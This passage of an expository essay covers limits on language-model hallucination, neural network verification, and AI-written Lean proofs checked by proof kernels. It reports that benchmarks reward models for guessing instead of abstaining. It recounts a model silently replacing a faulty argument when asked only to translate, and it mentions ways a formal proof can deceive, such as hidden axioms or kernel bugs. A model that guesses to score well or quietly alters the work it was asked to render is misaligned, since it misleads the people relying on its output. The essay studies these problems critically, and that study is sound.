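- Each false statement that the judge accepts adds 1/(2E) to the judge's error rate. But the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's own error rate.
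- The judge also rejects some true statements because the model gives them low probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements as much total probability as they have in real text. The true ones can account for very little of this, since they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must go to false statements.

Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate is therefore at least twice the judge's. A judge can learn to recognise correct spelling because spelling follows patterns, but no judge can recognise a correct birthday that is missing from the data, since birthdays follow no pattern.

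These theorems do not explain every hallucination. Capital cities appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times too, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for this and suggest that the networks may have too little capacity to store all the titles. Other errors come from the way a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as pieces such as "EEP", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

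The bounds also give no usable error rate for a particular product. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments on how hallucination depends on calibration and on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The effect sizes varied so much between models and datasets that the paper draws only qualitative conclusions.

### Abstaining, looking things up and current error rates

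Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, but that would not matter to its users. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because models can abstain.

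Searching a database or the web helps with recorded facts, including those that appear only once. The answer then depends on whether the source is right and whether the model reports it correctly. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a source, since a program that can compare the answer with the source could filter out such errors. But some questions have no answer in any source, so a model still has to recognise when to abstain.

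Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured how often leading models abstain and how often they are wrong. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answers twice and then withholds its answer if it judges the two to be inconsistent. The published scores imply these rates, to within about a percentage point:

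| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the model gave no answer. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The questions are also harder than most that people ask, so the figures are not error rates for everyday use.

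The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by two-thirds, but it would have lowered Gemini's score by ten points on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, so a developer can get a higher score on them by training the model to guess.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and a correct one earns 1, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L = 3. When the question stated the penalty, the check improved all four models' scores. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

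### Proofs about neural networks

For some small networks, researchers can prove a property for every input in a stated range. The most common property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the label. For an image, the specification might allow the brightness of every pixel to change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which permits far too many images to test one by one.

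Most of these networks are built from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.5 and 0.2, and each may change by 0.1. The first pixel, x₁, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second, x₂, between 0.1 and 0.3. Let a unit compute z = 2x₁ − 3x₂:

- The smallest possible z is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1.
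- The largest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9.
- The unit's output y therefore lies between 0 and 0.9.

If the network answers "cat" whenever 1 − y is positive, the proof is finished, because 1 − y is at least 0.1. This is abstract interpretation with ranges, as in the binary-search example, and it can raise the same kind of false alarm. Suppose the network instead answers "cat" whenever 2x₁ − y is positive. The ranges allow 2x₁ to be 0.8 while y is 0.9, which would change the label, but those two values can't occur together because y is large only when x₁ is large.

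A verifier can remove the false alarm by splitting the problem into two cases. If z is positive, then y = 2x₁ − 3x₂, so 2x₁ − y equals 3x₂, which is at least 0.3. If z is zero or negative, then y = 0, and 2x₁ − y is at least 0.8. The label is "cat" in both cases.

Each unit that could fall on either side of zero may double the number of cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is as hard as SAT in the worst case. A network can encode a SAT problem. For the clause a ∨ b, a unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b) returns 1 if a and b are both 0 (false) and 0 if either is 1 (true). Further units can reject inputs between 0 and 1. If the network adds up the outputs for all the clauses, the total can reach zero only if the clauses have a solution.

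*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8.

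The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that its verification problems cover changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The competition's vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights because their designers made them shallow and narrow enough to verify.

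Verifiable networks also tend to be less accurate. One image classifier in the 2026 competition, trained to be robust to changes of up to 2 brightness steps, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% are both correct and robust. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps labels only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were proved both correct and robust. Robustness does not guarantee correct labels, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

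Relying on a verifier's result means trusting the verifier's own software. Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN was one of them, with a single such failure. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so when the network runs, an input very close to the boundary can get a different label from the one exact arithmetic would give. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof for each claim that no counterexample exists, much as the SAT Competition does.

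### Why these proofs do not reach language models

DeepSeek-V3, the model that miscounted the Ds, has about 600 billion weights, more than 4,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. For networks too large for exact methods, two of the competing tools use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Even with a faster verifier, someone would have to state the property to be proved. "Small change" has a clear meaning for pixels but not for sentences, where adding "not" should alter the answer but a complete rewording may leave the meaning the same. A classifier produces one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model runs again for every token and adds each result to its input. A proof about a 500-token reply would therefore have to cover every sequence of tokens that sampling could produce. It would also need a formula that separates acceptable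 from unacceptable replies, and anything the formula left out would be a specification gap.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much researchers currently have to leave out of their proofs. One of its datasets concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A separate language model turns each question and several rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the designers draw a box around those points. The verifier then tries to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 weights gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the model that produced the points, so a rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box. It also does not cover the chatbot's reply. Still, the benchmark's designers suggest that verified classifiers could screen messages sent to a larger system.

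### The argument for exact learning

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that on tasks with clear rules, developers should aim for more than good average performance. Statistical learning minimises the average error over a distribution of inputs. Exact learning, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, requires the right answer on every input. A model that adds correctly in 99.9% of tests may be excellent by the statistical standard, but it fails the exact one.

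György and colleagues prove that a statistical learner can need an impractically large number of examples to learn even a very simple rule exactly, unless someone tailors the learning method and the training examples to the task. Their rule gives each of several yes-or-no inputs a weight and compares the total with a threshold. With fewer examples, the learner finds a shortcut that works on typical inputs and fails on others. This result applies to transformers trained by the usual methods. György and colleagues accept that no learner can be exact on tasks defined only through data, but they think exactness is possible for deduction, since formal systems already achieve it.

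One paper concludes that today's systems cannot become generally intelligent in a way that includes sound deduction. Its evidence is a list of failures on easy problems, such as counting, small sums and a travel-planning test on which GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that newer models often solve the reported problems, but argues that the improvement is probably not fundamental, because people keep finding new failures of the same kind.

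Such failures show that the models have no guarantee of correctness, since a single wrong sum refutes such a guarantee. They are much weaker evidence that a model cannot reason. Mathematicians also make mistakes in simple sums and sometimes publish proofs that contain errors, but nobody concludes from this that they can't do mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds correctly, although nothing guaranteed that it would.

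Even if training produced a model that always adds correctly, someone would still have to prove this from the weights, because testing could not confirm it.

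## When a language model writes the proof and a checker accepts it

Checking a single proof is far easier than proving something about the model that wrote it. A language model can therefore be wrong most of the time and still produce mathematics people can rely on, as long as a proof assistant checks every attempt.

### Why an unreliable model can give a reliable result

The model receives a formal statement and writes a proof, which Lean checks. If Lean returns an error message, the model revises the proof and submits it again. For example, if a model tries to prove the earlier theorem that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A but joins the two halves in the wrong order, the error message identifies the half with the wrong type. The model swaps the halves, and Lean accepts the proof. For a harder theorem, the model first breaks the statement into smaller ones and repeats this process for each.

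Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some theorem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A sound checker rejects every incorrect proof, so any proof it accepts is correct.

A reader in place of the checker might accept every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. If about one in 100 of the model's attempts is correct, this reader accepts about one correct proof and one wrong one per 100 attempts, so an accepted proof is right only half the time. If the statement is false, every proof of it is wrong, and after 500 attempts the chance that the reader has accepted at least one is 99.3%. The more attempts a model makes, the more it matters that the checker never accepts a wrong proof.

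Reliability therefore comes from the checker's soundness, and the model's job is to find the proof. If the loop ends without a proof, the statement may be false, or the model may have missed one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed in 2024 that the loop can also train a model. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements, and training reinforced whatever led to a proof that Lean accepted. Because the reward came from Lean and not from human ratings, an argument that looked convincing got no reward if Lean rejected it. People then translated the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest. Some took it up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. DeepMind published the full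 method in *Nature* in 2025.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

An Olympiad proof may fill a page, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem filled 129 and relied on decades of earlier work. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of it in eleven days in August 2026.

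Anthropic says the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of statements. When an agent cannot prove a statement directly, it splits it into smaller ones, and other agents work on any that still lack a proof. People wrote one line of Lean, which stated the theorem, and occasionally told the agents what to do first.

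Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, which contains plenty of mistakes. On the last evening, an agent objected to a lemma that another agent had approved. The argument for the lemma cancelled a factor from both sides of an equation, which is not always valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2, but 1 and 7 are different hours. The lemma was false as written. If no agent had noticed, they would have wasted time trying to prove it, but Lean would not have accepted the false lemma as a theorem.

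Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes that the smaller statements it uses are true. It therefore cannot detect circular reasoning, in which two statements both pass because each relies on the other. To rule this out, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which cannot contain circular proofs. Comparator and nanoda accepted the result.

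Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, also ran comparator on the proof. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the Lean proof "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because he was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was right and the Lean version follows it closely. To Buzzard, the interesting result is that a group of AI agents can now formalise thousands of pages of existing literature. He also notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. A formal proof that Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez had already written covers the smaller primes.

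Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof faster, in 28.7 hours, and at one-seventh of the length, with no researcher directing them. They had a head start because they received 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Fermat agents had a published proof to follow. Nobody had one for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function

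ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known estimate. Thousands of published results assume the conjecture is true.

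On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he released a four-page note and a Lean archive of about 17 million lines with no comments. The archive also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages and which he chose not to publish.

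The note gives the idea only in outline. Mathematicians had used Stepanov's method to prove an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros, so the proof builds a substitute from a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another.

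### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days earlier, on his blog Xena, Buzzard had posted four questions that people should ask before believing a Lean proof written by AI.

He first asks whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one. His example of a mismatch is Fermat's Last Theorem written as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". This statement is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, though it looks right.

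People wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. David Loeffler (2023), in *Riemann zeta*, announced that he had extended the zeta function beyond the original sum in about 800 lines of Lean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the formal statement of the hypothesis that is now in Mathlib. It states that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the first excluded zero is −2. The point s = 1 is excluded separately because a Lean function has to return a value everywhere, even where the usual zeta function is undefined.

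There is also some evidence that does not rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which concerns the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality does not mention the zeta function, so a mistake in that definition could not change its meaning.

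The next check is whether the code compiles. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Dozens of other people soon compiled them and got the same export file. A build in a sandbox without network access also produced an identical file.

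Buzzard's third question concerns code that compiles but proves something other than what its headline suggests. An author could alter the local copy of Mathlib so that "RiemannHypothesis" means something trivial, or add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute mentions the simpler trick of putting inconsistent assumptions in front of the theorem. Any conclusion follows from an assumption such as "let n be a number smaller than itself".

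Sutherland's log rules out each of these. The 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two are technical rules about when things count as equal, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. Volunteers also wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proofs. Comparator and con-leche independently confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly those statements, with no extra assumptions.

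Finally, Buzzard asks whether the proof exploits a kernel bug, as the Collatz "disproof" had in July. There was some reason to be careful, because the library uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-handling bug behind the fake Fermat proof from Trail of Bits. Volunteers exported the proof as 61.6 gigabytes of plain data, with no code that could run, and passed it to several checkers. Others worked through the compiled modules one at a time. This is how things stood at 22:05 UTC on the first day, according to Sutherland's log:

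| Checker | What it received | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Exported proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
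| Lean's official kernel | Exported proof | Still running, on one thread | No verdict yet |

Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean 4.36 gave no verdict because it did not support one data type in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version.

The next afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's questions and declared "full confidence" in the proof. It lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but Maier reports that this run had not finished on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy makes little difference, because the same kernel had already accepted every module and other checkers had accepted the file.

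A later, shorter proof is a better reason not to worry about it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels, including the official one, accepted the new proof the next day in a five-hour run.

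### What the certificate leaves out

The checks show that the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, but not why it is true, which of the 17 million lines contain the new ideas, or what else those ideas might prove. Alpöge himself wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Readers could follow Masullo's argument but could not be sure it was right, whereas they could be sure Alpöge's proof was right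 but could not follow it.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. The Lean code contains what a reader needs to fill these gaps, but someone still has to extract it. The shorter Lean proof should make that easier. Part of the original length may have been repetition, which is common in such proofs. In the Fermat proof, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of declarations found elsewhere.

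Unreadable proofs are also harder to maintain and reuse. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything they submit, so the proof cannot go into the library as it stands, and other mathematicians cannot easily build on it there.

Lance Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a proof people can follow. Tristan Buckmaster held back one result in September because its Lean check had not finished. Publishing the Lean proof first is sensible when AI produces arguments faster than referees can read them, but researchers may then have less reason to hurry with the explanation.

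### Who did what

Claude wrote the Lean code and, by Alpöge's account, had the decisive idea of using theta lifts. Alpöge chose the problem and directed the work, which ran from 6 October to 16 November according to his note. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He played a much larger part than people did in the Fermat run. This account of who did what relies on his own description, which outsiders cannot check as they can check the proof.

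The code builds on the Mathlib library and its definitions. Without Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers would have had to agree on what the hypothesis means in Lean before they could certify anything. The proof also uses a great deal of number theory that earlier mathematicians had published and Claude had to formalise.

The kernels contributed no ideas and would have accepted a dull proof just as readily, but people could believe this one within a day because the kernels accepted it. People had to set up and interpret those checks. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran theirs with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude had also written con-leche, so Claude helped to test its own proof. This would be a serious weakness if the result depended on Claude's report. But Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands for checking it, many people repeated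 the checks on their own machines, and nanoda is a separate program that predates the proof.

An earlier Anthropic paper on the zeta function shows one way to record such a division. It names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. It credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating the result. Anthropic explains that this made sense because the two mathematicians had examined the work and understood how it related to earlier results. Nobody could yet take that kind of responsibility for the whole Riemann proof.

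### Does this escape the trade-off between certainty and scope?

These proofs look like counterexamples to a general claim about AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that no system can be both provably free of error and open to the full variety of the real world. He defines two quantities:

- Certainty, C, is 1 minus the highest probability of error on any permitted input.
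- Scope, S, is K(inputs) + K(outputs), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

Floridi conjectures that C × S ≤ k for every sufficiently expressive system, where C is certainty, S is scope and k is a fixed constant. If this is right, a system that never errs has C = 1, so its scope cannot exceed k. A system with a larger scope must sometimes be wrong, however much training or engineering goes into it. Floridi contrasts the proof assistant Coq, which he considers certain but narrow, with AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs for many kinds of problem with no guarantee that they work. He does not prove the conjecture and suspects that it is an empirical regularity.

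Taken literally, the formula does not measure breadth. A few lines of code can list every possible text, so K is small for a chatbot that accepts any text. A list of a thousand random ten-digit numbers would score higher. Floridi also specifies that k is less than 1. Program lengths are whole numbers, so a system that never errs would need a scope of zero, but a correct proof checker has a scope above zero. A different measure of scope might fix this, and Floridi mentions that Alberto Messina has suggested one based on Shannon's information theory.

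The idea can still be tested without the formula. Suppose a loop takes any statement in Lean and either returns a proof or reports that it found none. If only returning an invalid proof counts as an error, and the checker is correct, C = 1. If failing to prove a provable statement also counts, C = 0, because C depends on the worst input, and for any time limit some theorems have no proof short enough to write down in time. Someone who relies on a proof needs only soundness, which the loop provides.

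The loop is not narrow in the ordinary sense either. Lean's kernel has checked Fermat's Last Theorem, the Riemann hypothesis and the compression code of lean-zip. Floridi does recommend hybrid systems, such as a car in which a verified controller handles the brakes while a neural network interprets the camera images and sometimes makes mistakes. The guarantee in that design covers only the brakes, whereas in the proof loop it covers everything the model submits, because a proof contains all the information needed to check it. A network that labels an image "pedestrian" doesn't supply the information needed to check the label.

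The combination therefore refutes the conjecture if scope means the range and difficulty of the problems a system can solve. It does not refute it if scope means whatever people might ask in ordinary language, because a kernel can check only formal statements. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement fits on two lines and experts had already vetted the definitions. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, is harder to state. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If one of the definitions in that code is wrong, a valid proof could establish the wrong theorem.

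## Translating ordinary language into formal statements

Even a statement that fits on one line can go wrong in translation. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem lacks the word "positive", which makes it false, but Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be perfectly grammatical. This slip would probably come to light, since no proof of the statement could pass. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous:

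| Formal statement about natural numbers | Status |
|---|---|
| For all a, b, c and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | False, because a, b and c can all be 0 |
| For all positive a, b, c and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | Fermat's Last Theorem |
| For all positive a, b, c there is an n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | True, with a proof of a few lines |

The last statement is true because either n = 3 or n = 4 always works. If a³ + b³ differs from c³, n = 3 works. If they are equal, a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ is smaller than c × (a³ + b³), which is c⁴, and n = 4 works. A kernel would correctly accept this proof. The file doesn't record which theorem the author meant, so someone has to compare the formula with the original sentence.

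Language models now do much of this translation, which is called autoformalisation. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that in February the task was difficult and the resulting code was very poor. By November, he was offering instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model could follow. He distinguishes autoformalisation, where the model works with little human input, from "semi-autoformalisation", where a person guides the definitions and statements. About ten hours of classes had taught him enough Lean to check that his own papers were formalised correctly. Checking is harder when the statement uses definitions that nobody has vetted, or when hundreds of papers arrive on one day.

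### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an internal model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more, but gives no number. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of papers with a complete Lean certificate at 42% in *On mass-produced math*. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. In the same post he refers to 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem came from a different paper. These figures need not conflict, because some code covers only part of a paper and OpenAI intended to add more.

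By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for around 38 of the 290 papers does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the translations were finished. But someone who sees "checked in Lean" next to such a paper could easily assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

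OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. None of the three had Lean code. Fourteen other papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

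At that point, they write, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena still described such checks as incomplete for many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Some of the formal statements are easy to check. One paper shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

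Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows a result until he has studied it. Anyone who has not compared the formal statement with the ordinary-language one is trusting the translator as well as Lean.

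### A statement that needs 5,600 lines of definitions

Some theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are hard to state formally because they involve many objects that Mathlib does not define. A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives another in the collection, and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Every finite group can be broken down into simple groups, which cannot be broken down further. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

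The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. On 26 October the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the Lean version has about 43.1 million lines.

The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library built on Mathlib. According to the Lean website, people plan Tau Ceti's contents, and AI contributors write and review the code. About 5,600 of the imported lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. If one of these definitions is wrong, Lean may have checked a different theorem. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

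Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom proved the theorem. If the agents had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would normally be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and no proof of it could pass. However, a proof does not rule out every error, because a theorem of the form "every finite simple group is on this list" stays true if the list also contains something that does not belong there. The theorem would even become trivial if the definition of one family accidentally covered all simple groups, but a trivial theorem should not need a proof of 43 million lines.

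Another way to test a definition is to prove known facts about it. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and several of the infinite families, and proves that each group is simple and how many elements it has. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. Size is not always enough, because two of the infinite families contain different groups of the same size. Höhn distinguishes these by counting classes of elements that are their own inverses. To apply such tests to Axiom's theorem, someone would have to prove the same facts about Tau Ceti's definitions, or prove that the two libraries define the same groups.

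Axiom's proof also departs from the published one in places. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one ingredient, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They avoided the problem by taking another route and published an explanation of the change. If a model replaces a faulty argument without saying so, readers will think Lean has confirmed the original.

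### When Lean checks a different argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily this happens. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, this "proof" and asked for a Lean version:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative, so p(x) ≥ 0.

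The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. The second step is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The claim does follow from the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², because x + 1 is nonnegative in the stated range and a square is never negative. The user had asked for a translation, but ChatGPT repaired the argument by finding the correct factorisation, and returned a Lean proof that compiled.

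The repair happens because a model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts some proof of the statement, and the kernel does not compare the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model has to find another proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version. The proof shows that solutions of these equations can "blow up" in finite time. Given a function F, Lemma 8.6 of the written paper finds the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F, and bounds the size of that function and its derivatives. In the paper, bounding the resulting function's first m derivatives requires a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires a bound on the first m + 5.

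The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k on a two-dimensional grid, and both require the sum of the waves' contributions to be finite. In the paper, the contributions shrink roughly like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean proof uses the fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative of F. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so four derivatives may well be enough. The Lean proof does not check the bound that the paper states, but Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong here. They found a second mismatch in a bound on pressure, where the Lean version contains an extra quantity and uses a substantially different argument.

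Neither mismatch casts doubt on the blow-up theorem, because Lean accepted a complete formal proof of it, and that proof's validity doesn't depend on the written paper. The functions in Lemma 8.6 have derivatives of every order, so a fifth derivative is always available, and the weaker bound was enough for the Lean proof. The mismatches do affect people who read the paper to learn the method or who want to use the four-derivative bound in their own work, since they have to check the written argument themselves.

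### How hard faithful translation can be

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translating whole texts. Their example is a textbook that lists all polynomials p with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables, and then picks one. The textbook takes m to be the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

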